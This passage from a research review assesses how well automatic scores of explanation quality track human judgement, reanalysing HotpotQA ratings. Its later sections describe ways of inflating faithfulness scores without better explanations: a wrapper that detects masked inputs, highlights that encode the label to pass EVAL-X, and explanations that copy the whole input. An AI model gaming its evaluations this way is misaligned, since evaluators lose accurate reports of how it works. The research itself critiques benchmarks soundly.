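The separation between joint-F1 and the ratings is probably less sharp than the grouping suggests. A loading of 0.55 means the sentence factor accounts for only about 30% of the variance in joint-F1. Joint-F1 probably also loads on the ratings' factor, because it combines joint precision and joint recall, which both group with the ratings. The published table doesn't show this second loading because it gives only one per measure.

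### LocA and the choice of ranking criterion

LocA, the answer-location score, measures whether a system's explanations contain its answers. Schuff and colleagues introduced it in their 2020 paper, *F1 is Not Enough!*, because joint-F1 can reward an explanation that omits the sentence with the answer, as in the Ghanzi example. If A is the number of answers, I the number that lie inside the selected sentences and O the number that lie outside, then

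LocA = I / (A + O)

A system with 80 of 100 answers inside its explanations has a LocA of 80/120 = 0.67, and one with all 100 inside has a LocA of 1. LocA needs no reference annotations, and a wrong answer can get full credit if the explanation shows where it came from. But a system can also get a perfect LocA by returning every sentence it was given, as the synthetic system with all sentences does.

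Rankings change considerably with the criterion. Among the nine ranked systems, S2G-large is fourth on joint-F1, third on usability and last on LocA. FE2H on ALBERT leads the real systems on all three. Because of these disagreements, Schuff and colleagues propose leaderboards that rank systems on several scores without averaging them.

S2G-large's last place may be a measurement error. A LocA of 0.12 implies that only about 21% of its answers occur in its selected sentences, the same share as for random answers. Yet its answer-F1 is 80 and its fact-F1 is 88, so most of its answers should be in those sentences. Workers also gave its explanations 6.1 for both utility and consistency. The leaderboard predictions did not include answer positions, so the researchers searched the text for each answer as a string. If S2G-large writes its answers in lower case, for example, a case-sensitive search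 would miss many of them, whereas HotpotQA's own script ignores case.

The reference answers and sentences have a perfect joint-F1 but rank only ninth on usability, tied with IRC. (Schuff and colleagues write "eighth", but eight systems have higher averages.) Even the synthetic system that returns all 41 sentences scores slightly higher. The researchers take this as a sign that these workers needed something different from what HotpotQA's designers assumed users need.

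The differences are too small to support that conclusion. The usability questionnaire has four items, each scored from 0 to 6, so five workers can give a system at most 120 points. The reference system received 100 points, the system with all sentences 103, and the four systems tied for fourth place 104 each. Slightly higher ratings from one worker could have moved the reference system up five places. FE2H on ALBERT has a more substantial lead, with 117 points.

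### Five workers per system

Workers often disagreed about the same output. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.42 for correctness, 0.33 for consistency and 0.30 for utility. Schuff and colleagues say that they wanted subjective judgements rather than clean annotations, and that noisy ratings can still be adequate for comparing systems.

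This is true if enough people rate each system. Here, each worker rated only one system, so a system that happened to get five lenient workers would look better than it is. Asking the same workers more questions would not correct for their leniency. The researchers simulated smaller question pools and found that the correlations were stable with as few as 20 questions, but this doesn't show whether another 75 workers would rank the systems in the same order.

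Some of the published averages also look inconsistent. AMGN and DecompRC have an average correctness rating of 0.9, on a scale where random answers average 1.0 and reference answers 2.0. AMGN's answer-F1 is 83, so its answers can't be worse than random ones. The researchers may have recorded the ratings for these two systems on a different scale.

### Studies of free-text explanations

The weak correlations on HotpotQA are consistent with earlier results for free-text explanations. In *e-ViL*, Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) collected ratings for 3,566 explanations that four models had written for questions about images. Three people rated each explanation. They first answered the question, then judged whether the explanation justified the answer, choosing from "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no". The researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who had answered the question incorrectly.

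The best overall correlation, the 0.29 mentioned earlier, came from BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in two texts. The results varied greatly between the three datasets:

| Score | VQA-X (questions about images) | e-SNLI-VE (does a statement fit an image?) | VCR (questions about film scenes) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
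| BERTScore | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| BLEURT | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

Kayser and colleagues suggest that explanations of film scenes are more complex and speculative, so a good one can be phrased in more ways and a reference text matches fewer of them. The same score can therefore be a fair guide on one dataset and almost useless on another. These correlations are for single explanations, each rated by only three people. Averaging over hundreds of explanations removes much of the noise, so a score could still rank whole models better than a correlation of 0.29 suggests. The researchers tuned their own models with a combination of automatic scores because human evaluation of every setting would have cost too much.

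Clinciu and colleagues studied explanations of Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another), and BLEURT was the score that reached 0.39. The correlation of 0.82 between the two human ratings is not a fair target for an automatic score, because the same people gave both ratings and a good general impression can raise both.

BLEURT, which was trained to predict human ratings of text, has done better on some tasks than on others. It did worse than METEOR on the image questions. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) examined whether BLEURT could replace a user study for systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Even large differences between the systems' automatic scores did not appear in people's ratings of their explanations. *Chain of Explanation* (2022) reports that BLEURT was among the three scores that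 agreed best with human ratings of 68 explanations of why a post is hateful.

### Newer studies

Most validation studies from 2025 and 2026 found that automatic scores are weak substitutes for human ratings. The closest recent counterpart to the HotpotQA study is *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026). A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output, such as a different odour that would make the model classify a poisonous mushroom as edible. The researchers had 167 people rate 85 such explanations from three datasets, with about 24 people per explanation, and compared the ratings with seven common metrics.

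Only one metric, the trust score, correlated significantly with overall rated quality, at 0.31. It measures how much closer the changed input lies to examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The correlations for the other six metrics were all below 0.1 in absolute value. The direction of the relationship also depended on the dataset. People seemed to prefer fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity levels. For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly.

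Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the metrics with five kinds of prediction model. On average, even the best kind predicted ratings worse than guessing the mean.

The explanations varied little in quality, which probably lowered the correlations. All 85 came from the same generation method, and their average quality ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a four-point scale. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It is good evidence that none of the metrics can replace human ratings on these datasets, but it can't rule out modest correlations.

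Simpler properties are easier to score. In *ELI-Why* (2025), scores from a standard readability formula had a correlation ratio of 0.425 with the educational background that readers associated with an explanation. The correlation ratio measures how strongly a number is related to a category, on a scale from 0 to 1. But an explanation can be at the right reading level and still be wrong.

Language models used as judges are a more serious alternative. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) found that ChatGPT's ratings correlated well with human ratings for explanations about logical reasoning and misinformation, but less well for implicit hate speech. Clarity was harder to judge than informativeness. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic scores for all kinds of generated text, cites a comparison in which ratings from language models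 matched human ratings better than older scores did. The correlations with human ratings were still low to moderate and varied widely between methods.

*ExCritique* (2026) interviewed nine practitioners, all of whom said that automatic judges and metrics were becoming a popular way to measure explanation quality. Those in industry almost always used them by default for open-ended text because they rarely had time for human annotation. The practitioners also found the scores hard to interpret and verify.

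### Ratings compared with performance

Ratings measure how good an explanation seems to people, but its purpose may be to help them catch errors. An earlier experiment in *F1 is Not Enough!* tested more directly whether explanations do this. Schuff and colleagues showed 40 people either the output of one of three question-answering models or the reference annotations, and asked them to judge whether each of 25 answers was correct.

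The model with the highest joint-F1 (52.5, against 50.7 and 49.7 for the others) had the lowest LocA (0.60, against 0.71 and 0.68), and its users accepted wrong answers most often. LocA ranked the four conditions correctly for this kind of error, while joint-F1 did not. This match could be chance, because a random order of four matches a given order one time in 24, and the researchers compared more than a dozen scores with ten measures of human performance and judgement. The later HotpotQA study doesn't confirm LocA's advantage. Across the nine ranked systems, LocA's tau with usability is 0.28, half that of joint-F1, although the doubtful value for S2G-large contributes to this.

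The HotpotQA workers also had no way to check whether an explanation was faithful. Schuff and colleagues state that they assume faithfulness, but their 2020 experiments give reason for doubt. They deleted up to four of the sentences that one model had selected as evidence, starting with those it ranked most relevant. The model still gave the same answer for 23% of the questions. It may have used other sentences or guessed. Dembinsky and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for whether explanations help people, but recommend testing faithfulness separately.

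Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied the faithfulness of explanations in a controlled experiment. They simulated an AI that sorted line charts into two classes according to a known part of each chart. The explanation was a highlighted region that overlapped with that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. The 200 participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback.

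Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the drop from 70% to 55% made no further difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A higher faithfulness score may therefore not improve understanding. Baer and colleagues also review three earlier studies of image explanations, none of which found that such scores reliably predicted people's performance.

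In an exploratory analysis, participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy only in the group given fully correct explanations. If this also holds for question answering, ratings like those from the HotpotQA workers are least informative for systems whose explanations are partly unfaithful.

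## Did the HotpotQA score lose validity over time?

The HotpotQA study is also the most direct test of whether a proxy score becomes less valid as teams compete on it. Schuff and colleagues grouped their ten real systems by submission date, using a sliding 12-month window, and calculated Kendall's tau between joint-F1 and the workers' ratings for each window. The early correlations were moderately positive. Later ones were lower, and some were negative, though usability was an exception. The researchers took this as support for Goodhart's law but describe the study as initial evidence.

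An important strength of the design is that workers rated systems from all years in a single study, so a change of raters cannot explain a difference between early and late systems. Test-set overfitting is also an unlikely cause, because the workers saw output for the same hidden questions that were used to compute the scores. The design's weakness is that it covers only a small number of systems.

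### At most four systems per window

*Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing* (Schuff, 2024) shows five windows, each starting six months after the one before. The ten systems' submission dates, listed on the official HotpotQA leaderboard, run from 27 February 2019 for DecompRC to 28 January 2022 for FE2H on ALBERT. No 12-month period contains more than five of the systems, and none of the five windows contains more than four.

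The correlations in the table below are recalculated from each system's joint-F1 and average ratings and do not appear in the paper. They use tau-b, a variant of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties. The average ratings come from *How (Not) To Evaluate Explanation Quality*, the first version of the paper, which gives them to three decimals. Each window includes all of its first and last months.

| Window | Systems | Consistency | Utility | Usability |
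|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2019 to Jan 2020 | DecompRC, GRN, SAE, HGN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Jul 2019 to Jul 2020 | SAE, HGN, Longformer, IRC | 0.00 | -0.67 | 0.55 |
| Jan 2020 to Jan 2021 | Longformer, IRC, AMGN, S2G-large | -0.67 | -0.67 | 0.18 |
| Jul 2020 to Jul 2021 | AMGN, S2G-large, Text-CAN | -0.33 | -1.00 | 0.00 |
| Jan 2021 to Jan 2022 | S2G-large, Text-CAN, FE2H on ALBERT | 1.00 | -0.33 | 1.00 |

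The correlation with consistency falls at first but returns to 1.00 in the last window. If the windows end on the first day of the month instead, the last one contains only S2G-large and Text-CAN, and the correlation is still 1.00. With only two systems, tau must be 1 or -1 unless they tie. Neighbouring windows also share systems, so one unusual system can affect two or three points in a row and make a sudden change look gradual.

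The published correlations must come from a different calculation, because the vertical axis of Schuff's graph runs from about -0.4 to 0.6 and could not show a value of 1.00. The researchers probably treated each worker's session as a separate data point, as they seem to have done for their other correlations. Their analysis code would confirm this or rule it out, but they do not appear to have released it.

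Using sessions gives more data points but no more systems. Ratings from twenty workers can show fairly precisely how four systems compare, but they provide little information about other systems from the same year. The method also limits how high tau-b can go, because workers who rated the same system share one joint-F1 value. Suppose five workers rate each system, no two workers give the same rating, and every rating of a higher-scoring system is above every rating of a lower-scoring one. Tau-b is then 0.89 with four systems, 0.85 with three, and 0.75 with two. Some of the published decline could therefore come from windows with fewer systems, although this limit cannot make a correlation negative.

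### Early and late systems compared

Dividing the systems into two periods avoids the overlap between windows. Four systems date from 2019, five from May 2020 to February 2021, and one, FE2H on ALBERT, from almost a year later. The values below are again recalculated from the system averages.

| Tau between joint-F1 and | 2019 (4 systems) | May 2020 to Feb 2021 (5 systems) | The same five and FE2H on ALBERT |
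|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1.00 | -0.40 | 0.07 |
| Utility | 1.00 | -0.60 | -0.47 |
| Correctness | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Usability | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

When all ten systems are included, the score's correlation with usability hardly changes between the periods. Its correlation with consistency falls from perfect to almost zero, and its correlation with utility becomes negative.

These values are sensitive to small differences in the ratings. With the revised paper's averages, which are rounded to one decimal, the two later correlations with consistency become -0.53 and 0.00. The change comes from IRC and Text-CAN, whose average consistency ratings of 5.976 and 5.984 both round to 6.0. Each average covers 125 ratings, so the gap of 0.008 equals one point on one rating.

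Some of the data are also doubtful:

- **DecompRC.** Although this system reports only answers, the revised paper gives it a joint-F1 of 45.2 and an average of 1.4 selected sentences per question. The first version leaves its joint-F1 blank, as the leaderboard does. Without DecompRC, the 2019 group has three systems, which joint-F1 puts in the same order as all four ratings do. A random order of three systems would match a given rating one time in six.
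- **SAE.** The predictions that the researchers label SAE have a joint-F1 of 62.92, an answer-F1 of 72.77 and a fact-F1 of 82.82. SAE's leaderboard entry has 64.96, 73.58 and 84.63. The researchers' figures exactly match those of PIPE, an anonymous entry from May 2019. Either date falls in 2019, so the comparison of the two periods is unaffected.
- **Correctness ratings.** The implausible averages of 0.9 for AMGN and DecompRC appear only in the revised paper. The first version has 1.84 and 1.74, about twice as much, so the revision probably halved these two averages by mistake. The table above uses the earlier figures.

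### How often chance would produce such a fall

A random order of four systems matches the joint-F1 order exactly 4.2% of the time, and either matches or exactly reverses it 8.3% of the time. Even a tau of 1.00 among four systems is therefore not significant in the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. Among five systems, a random order gives a tau of at least 0.40 in either direction about half the time, so the later correlation of -0.40 with consistency is weak evidence.

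The more relevant test compares the two periods. If submission date made no difference, any four of the ten systems would be equally likely to be the early ones. There are 210 ways to choose those four. For each choice, one can calculate how much tau falls from the four systems to the other six.

The fall in consistency is at least as large as the real one in 20 of the 210 choices (10%), and the fall in utility is in only 5 (2%). The utility result would be fairly strong if the researchers had examined only that rating, but they examined several, and at least one of four unrelated tests will reach the 2% level by chance about 9% of the time. Without DecompRC, there are 84 ways to choose three early systems out of nine, and the shares rise to 19% for consistency and 6% for utility.

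Joint-F1 may therefore have become a worse guide to utility, but ten systems are too few to establish this. Researchers would need about 34 systems from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an ordinary correlation from 0.8 to 0.37. The leaderboard has 76 ranked entries in its distractor setting, but only 27 are from before 2020, so even a study of every entry would have had too few systems from the earlier period.

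### How the leaderboard's scores rose

Goodhart's law concerns what happens when people are under pressure to raise a score, so the leaderboard's history matters. The baseline system from October 2018 had a joint-F1 of 40.16. The table shows the best system at the end of each year among the entries still listed on the HotpotQA leaderboard.

| Year | New ranked entries | Best joint-F1 so far | That system's answer-F1 | That system's fact-F1 |
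|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 59.61 | 68.06 | 84.49 |
| 2019 | 25 | 74.21 | 82.19 | 88.47 |
| 2020 | 16 | 74.88 | 83.02 | 88.85 |
| 2021 | 24 | 75.72 | 83.61 | 88.95 |
| 2022 | 7 | 76.95 | 84.86 | 89.41 |
| 2023 | 2 | 77.54 | 85.04 | 90.09 |

The record joint-F1 rose by 34 points in the first 14 months and by only 3.3 points in the next 44. Much of the early gain came from one system, QFE, which appeared six weeks after the baseline and raised fact-F1 from 64.49 to 84.49. From then until 2023, the best system's answer-F1 rose by 17 points and its fact-F1 by less than 6. Most of the later progress in joint-F1 therefore came from better answers, although the score is supposed to reflect explanations as well.

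Scores rose fastest under competition in 2019, when joint-F1 still agreed with the ratings in this small sample. This does not rule out Goodhart's law, since teams may make real improvements first and exploit the score when these run out. But few of the later systems in the study are good examples of successful optimisation. IRC was about 15 points below the record when its team submitted it, and Text-CAN was about 9 points below.

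Of the ten systems, only HGN (September 2019) and FE2H on ALBERT (January 2022) set a joint-F1 record when they entered the leaderboard. They also have the two highest averages for both usability and consistency. If pursuing joint-F1 had produced systems that merely score well, one would expect the record-setters to be among the weaker systems on these two measures.

### Metric overfitting

If systems overfit the metric over time, workers should rate later systems lower than earlier systems with similar scores. Some pairs fit this prediction. HGN, from 2019, has a joint-F1 of 71.0 and an average consistency of 6.3, while AMGN, from late 2020, has a joint-F1 of 74.2 but an average consistency of 5.8. Longformer and S2G-large also score slightly higher than HGN on joint-F1 but lower on consistency, utility and usability.

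At the lower end of the leaderboard, the pattern is reversed. GRN, from 2019, and IRC, from 2020, have similar joint-F1 scores (58.5 and 59.2), but workers gave IRC a usability of 83.3 against GRN's 68.3, and also preferred it on consistency and utility. Overfitting to the metric could still have affected only the systems near the top, where teams had more reason to gain another point. But that does not explain why FE2H on ALBERT, which has the highest score, did so well.

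Joint-F1 may also have been a weak guide from early on. In the small 2020 experiment in *F1 is Not Enough!*, LocA matched users' errors better than joint-F1 did. If joint-F1 was already weak in 2020, the correlations among the 2019 systems may have been high by chance.

### Systems that readers could hardly tell apart

If range restriction caused the fall, correlations should shrink towards zero but recover when a clearly different system joins the group. The later systems partly fit this pattern. Their usability scores range only from 83.3 to 88.3, compared with 68.3 to 90.0 in 2019. Adding FE2H on ALBERT, which scores 97.5, raises the correlation with usability from 0.36 to 0.60.

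Joint-F1 scores were about as spread out among the three ranked systems from 2019 as among the next five, with standard deviations of about 6.4 and 6.3 points. In the textbook case of range restriction, the scores cover a narrower range, so the formula would predict almost no fall in correlation for these systems. Only the ratings moved closer together, with average consistency spanning 0.88 points in the first group and 0.30 in the second.

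The ratings may have reached a practical ceiling. Workers gave the reference answers and sentences an average utility of 6.2 on the seven-point scale, and four of the five later systems scored between 6.1 and 6.3. Workers apparently found these systems' explanations about as useful as the annotators' own selection, so a system could gain many points of joint-F1 and still have little room to improve its rating. Extending a straight line through the three ranked systems from 2019 gives a consistency rating of 8.3 at perfect joint-F1, which is above the scale's maximum of 7.

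A ceiling makes joint-F1 less informative about the leading systems, even if no one has exploited it. As with an exploited score, someone choosing among those systems can no longer assume that a higher score means a noticeably better explanation. But harder questions or a more sensitive test of usefulness might separate the systems again, whereas a score that teams had learned to exploit would need replacing.

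A ceiling alone should give correlations near zero. The correlation with utility is clearly negative, so there must be at least one other cause, though it may only be chance.

### Differences between groups of five workers

Noise in the ratings would make the correlations erratic, especially among systems of similar quality, and the noise here could be considerable. Single utility ratings have a standard deviation of 1.88. If all 125 ratings of a system were independent, their average would have a standard error of about 0.17, which is larger than the gaps between most of the later systems. The ratings are not independent, since each worker gave 25 of them, so the actual error could be larger. But ratings near the top of the scale probably vary less, which would reduce it.

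The workers who rated IRC also spent longer on each question, averaging 118 seconds compared with 42 for those who rated Longformer, although IRC's explanations are only about 14 words longer. Some workers commented that they considered a question's difficulty when judging the system. Each worker received a random 25 of the 100 questions, so some may have rated the system more generously because their questions looked hard.

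The choice of questions also adds noise. The recalculated correlations use joint-F1 over all 7,405 test questions, while the ratings cover at most 100. A system's joint-F1 on those 100 could easily differ by a few points from its score on the whole test. S2G-large, Longformer and AMGN are within two points of one another, so they may rank differently on the sampled questions than on the leaderboard.

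One group of workers' ratings can change the correlation considerably. AMGN has the second-highest joint-F1 of the ten systems but the lowest consistency and utility of the six submitted after 2019. Removing it from those six raises the correlation between joint-F1 and consistency from 0.07 to 0.40. AMGN's explanations may be worse, or the five workers who rated them may have been strict. We would need new ratings of the same output to find out which.

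### New kinds of systems

A correlation can also change because later systems present evidence differently. IRC returns an average of 2.9 sentences per question, compared with 2.4 for the reference and 2.2 to 2.3 for the other systems submitted after 2019. Suppose the annotators marked two sentences and a system returns both plus a third. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its fact-F1 is 0.80, though a reader might welcome the extra context. IRC has the lowest fact-F1 of the later systems, 79.4, but the highest utility in the study, 6.34, which is above the reference output's.

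If such differences caused the fall, correlations should be higher among systems of the same kind. The evidence is mixed. Removing IRC from the five systems of 2020 and early 2021 raises the correlation with utility from -0.60 to -0.33 but lowers the correlation with consistency from -0.40 to -0.67.

Research on other explanation tasks confirms that a score can be less accurate for some kinds of systems than for others. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021) compares three models that build explanations from several facts. One generates the explanations, one ranks candidate facts and one uses schemas, which are general patterns of explanation. Automatic scoring underestimated the models' performance by up to 36% compared with full manual judgements by experts, and it underestimated some models more than others. A leaderboard's ranking can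 therefore become less accurate when a new kind of system joins, even if no team has tried to exploit the score.

Of these explanations, small samples and ratings near their ceiling have the best support, because both are visible in the data. Metric overfitting remains possible, particularly for AMGN and its neighbours. The study is too small to show that joint-F1 lost validity, but it gives little reason to trust the score for choosing among the leading systems.

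### HotpotQA since 2023

Further submissions are unlikely to settle the question. In a June 2025 copy of the official HotpotQA leaderboard, the newest entry in the distractor setting is still the one from August 2023. The full wiki setting has a few later entries, but its record of 72.00 dates from May 2021. The newest full wiki entry, a Mistral system from June 2024, has an answer-F1 of 22.14 and a fact-F1 of 0.

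Researchers still use HotpotQA, but now seem to score mostly the answers. The benchmark tracker Codesota, updated in May 2026, uses answer-F1 as its headline figure and lists only two models. Another tracker, wizwand, includes HotpotQA results for retrieval, uncertainty estimation and question answering over long documents. Even where the task includes selecting supporting sentences, wizwand's headline score is the share of answers that match the reference exactly. These trackers are incomplete, but they suggest that few teams now compete on identifying HotpotQA's supporting facts. There is therefore little evidence on whether joint-F1 would remain valid if teams competed on it again with current language models.

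## Experiments that raise explanation scores without improving explanations

The systems on the HotpotQA leaderboard differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much of a high joint-F1 comes from better explanations. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a single trick to one system without changing its explanations. The main experiments of this kind study highlight explanations and scores that depend on deleting parts of the input.

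### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two widely used scores of this kind come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. The benchmark measures an explanation's plausibility by its overlap with these passages. It measures faithfulness with two scores that track the model's confidence as a program deletes parts of the text, without using the human marks.

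Let x be a text, e the highlighted words and x \ e the text without them. Let f be the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted for the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) - f(x \ e)

sufficiency = f(x) - f(e)

High comprehensiveness means the model loses confidence when the highlighted words are removed. Low sufficiency means the model is almost as confident with only the highlighted words as with the full text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks*, reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores, and the figures below use this convention.

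Their example is the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." A model labels it positive with a confidence of 0.7, and the explanation highlights "like" and "acting is great". When the model sees only these words, its confidence is 0.8, so sufficiency is 0.8 - 0.7 = 0.1. When they are removed, leaving "I this movie. The", its confidence falls to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3.

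Nobody would write "I this movie. The" as a review, and a program can learn to recognise such fragments. Someone who controls the model can therefore make it respond differently to them:

| | Ordinary model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the full review | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Confidence on the highlighted words | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Confidence on the remaining words | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 0.7 |
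| Sufficiency | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The altered model gives the review the same label, confidence and highlights. Its scores are also the best possible. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed f(x) and sufficiency cannot exceed 1 - f(x), so their sum is at most 1.

### A wrapper that recognises masked text

Hsia and colleagues built this kind of altered model by putting a wrapper around an ordinary one. The wrapper contains a second language model, the case detector, which they trained on three versions of every training text: the full text, the highlighted words alone, and the text without them. The detector also learns which label the highlights belong to, so with two labels it distinguishes five cases.

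If the detector recognises a full text, the wrapper passes it to the original model and returns that model's output. If the detector recognises only the words highlighted for a label, the wrapper returns a confidence of 1 for that label. If it recognises a text with the highlighted words removed, the wrapper returns 0.

The researchers highlighted the 10% of words ranked highest by each of three methods. Attention uses weights that the model computes while it processes the text. Integrated Gradients adds up the effect of each word as the input changes gradually from blank to complete. LIME estimates each word's importance from the model's predictions for many versions of the text with words deleted. They used random highlights as a baseline. The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews (Movies) and yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ).

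| Highlights | Movies, original | Movies, wrapped | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Sufficiency rose less, by an average of 0.05 on Movies and 0.20 on BoolQ. On Movies, the original model already averaged 85.8% confidence when given only the highlighted words. It also averaged 77.7% confidence without them, which left far more room to raise comprehensiveness. Film reviews in this dataset average 774 tokens (words or parts of words), so removing a tenth of them usually leaves plenty of evidence.

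Random highlights have nothing to do with how a model works, but on a wrapped model they scored higher than any other method did on an unwrapped one. One row behind this comparison is probably wrong, because the paper gives identical figures for random highlights on Movies and BoolQ, for both scores and both models. The two scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, add up to f(e) - f(x \ e), the model's confidence on the highlighted words minus its confidence on the rest. For random highlights on Movies, the paper's graph shows the original model's confidence as 64.8% on the highlighted words and 94.8% on the rest, a sum of -0.30, but the table implies -0.05. The graph and the table agree for the other three methods, so someone probably copied the random row for Movies from BoolQ.

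The finding holds without that row. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, wrapped random highlights reached a comprehensiveness score of 0.75, while no unwrapped method exceeded 0.31.

The wrapper barely affected predictions, because the detector recognised 99% of full texts. Prediction scores did not change on Movies or BoolQ, and the largest fall on any dataset was 1.5 points. It is less certain that LIME's explanations stayed the same, because LIME works by deleting words. The wrapper might misclassify some of LIME's trial texts as masked, so rerunning LIME on the wrapped model could produce different highlights. Random highlights avoid this problem because they do not depend on the model.

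People want an explanation of how a model handles ordinary reviews. On those, the wrapped model runs the original one, so the same highlights should be about equally faithful to both, yet the scores for the two models differ by as much as 0.71. The comprehensiveness of 0.89 correctly describes how the wrapped model handles fragments, because it loses all confidence when someone deletes the highlighted words.

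### Highlights that encode the label

Some systems train two models together, one to select a few parts of the input and one to predict the label from that selection. The selection is supposed to explain the prediction. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the two models can learn to use the selection as a code for the label instead. On images of handwritten digits, one such system reached 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel, because the selecting model had already recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position.

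EVAL-X is a separate evaluator that helps detect explanations that encode the label. It learns to predict the true label from inputs in which each part has a one-half chance of being hidden. Because the hiding is random, the pattern of hidden parts carries no information about the label, so the evaluator doesn't learn to use that pattern as a code. Researchers then give it only the parts of an input that the explanation selects. If its accuracy is much lower than that of the system under test, the explanation probably encodes the label.

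Hsia and colleagues produced encoded explanations that pass this check. For every word in the Movies training set, they compared how often it occurs in positive and in negative reviews. At test time they took the model's predicted label and highlighted the words in the review that most favour that label. The procedure uses nothing from the model except its answer. The model's accuracy was 92.5%, and the evaluator's accuracy depended on how many words it received:

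| Highlighted words | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accuracy (%) | 61.5 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 92.4 |

Hsia and colleagues count a drop of 10% as detection, which puts the cutoff at about 83%. EVAL-X therefore detects the code at one or five words and narrowly misses it at ten. The ten-word result has a spread of 5.4 points across five evaluators, so some of them may have detected it. From 20 words on, the average is clearly above the cutoff.

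Unlike the single pixel, these highlights are real evidence for the label, because words that are much more common in positive reviews do indicate that a review is positive. EVAL-X tests whether an explanation supports the label, so the highlights should pass by that standard. But they do not explain how the model reached its prediction. If a model misclassified a favourable review as hostile because of its length, this procedure would still highlight the most hostile words in it.

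In a second attack, anyone with access to the evaluator can try the words of a review one at a time and highlight one that makes the evaluator give the desired label. A single highlighted word is then enough for the evaluator's accuracy to match the model's. Without access, a team can train its own evaluators from the public recipe and choose words by majority vote. Hsia and colleagues did this with four such evaluators and report that highlights of 50 or more words pass.

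### Repeating the whole input

One test of the faithfulness of free-text explanations inserts a word into the input and keeps the cases in which the model's prediction changes. The score is the share of these cases in which the explanation mentions the inserted word. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (2025) points out that a model can get a perfect score by copying its entire input into every explanation.

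The paper generalizes this into a definition. A metric is gameable up to a given score if a model can reach that score, even on unlimited data, when the words its explanations mention are statistically independent of the words that affect its predictions. The definition also suggests a fix. Researchers can take the inserted words that did not change the prediction and subtract the share of them that the explanations mention, which lowers the copying model's score from 1 to 0.

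### Whether effort on a good benchmark should bring progress

Hsia and colleagues argue that trying to raise a score within the rules is not mere gaming, because benchmarks exist to inspire such attempts, and on a good benchmark they should produce something useful. Researchers had to make real advances in computer vision to lower the error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Work on raising ROUGE scores transformed automatic summarisation, even though ROUGE is a weak proxy for the quality of summaries. The wrapper reaches nearly the best possible score but produces nothing useful, so Hsia and colleagues conclude that these metrics are not suitable as benchmarks.

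The comparison with ImageNet leaves out two differences. First, an ImageNet system cannot see the correct labels that determine its score. Zhou and Shah (2022) note in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that comprehensiveness and sufficiency involve no such hidden information, so anyone with the model and the text can compute the score and search for the highlights that maximise it. Second, entrants who supply their own models control the confidence values from which ERASER's scores are calculated. The wrapper depends entirely on this control, so organisers could prevent it by fixing the model and accepting only highlights. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against ranking teams by these scores when each team brings its own model, but much weaker evidence against using them to compare highlights for a single model.

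The experiment also does not show that any team has done this, because Hsia and colleagues wrapped their own models and did not examine other teams' entries. To copy them, a team would have to deliberately train a new detector for each combination of model and highlighting method. Teams are also under less pressure on ERASER than on HotpotQA. DeYoung and colleagues released the test sets publicly, called the metrics a starting point, and preferred the term "results board" to "leaderboard" because they did not want to favour any one metric.

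### Optimising the highlights for a fixed model

Zhou and Shah kept the model fixed and changed only the highlights. For a model that classifies sentences from film reviews, they searched for the ranking of words with the highest sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The search first tries every word as the most important, keeps the 100 best candidates, then tries every remaining word in second place, and so on.

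They expected that such highlights might exploit the two scores and do badly on others, as Goodhart's law would suggest. This mostly did not happen:

| Highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Share of words to delete before the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.74 | -0.02 | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.68 | -0.03 | 28.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | -0.04 | 39.6% |
| Random | 0.22 | -0.21 | 72.3% |

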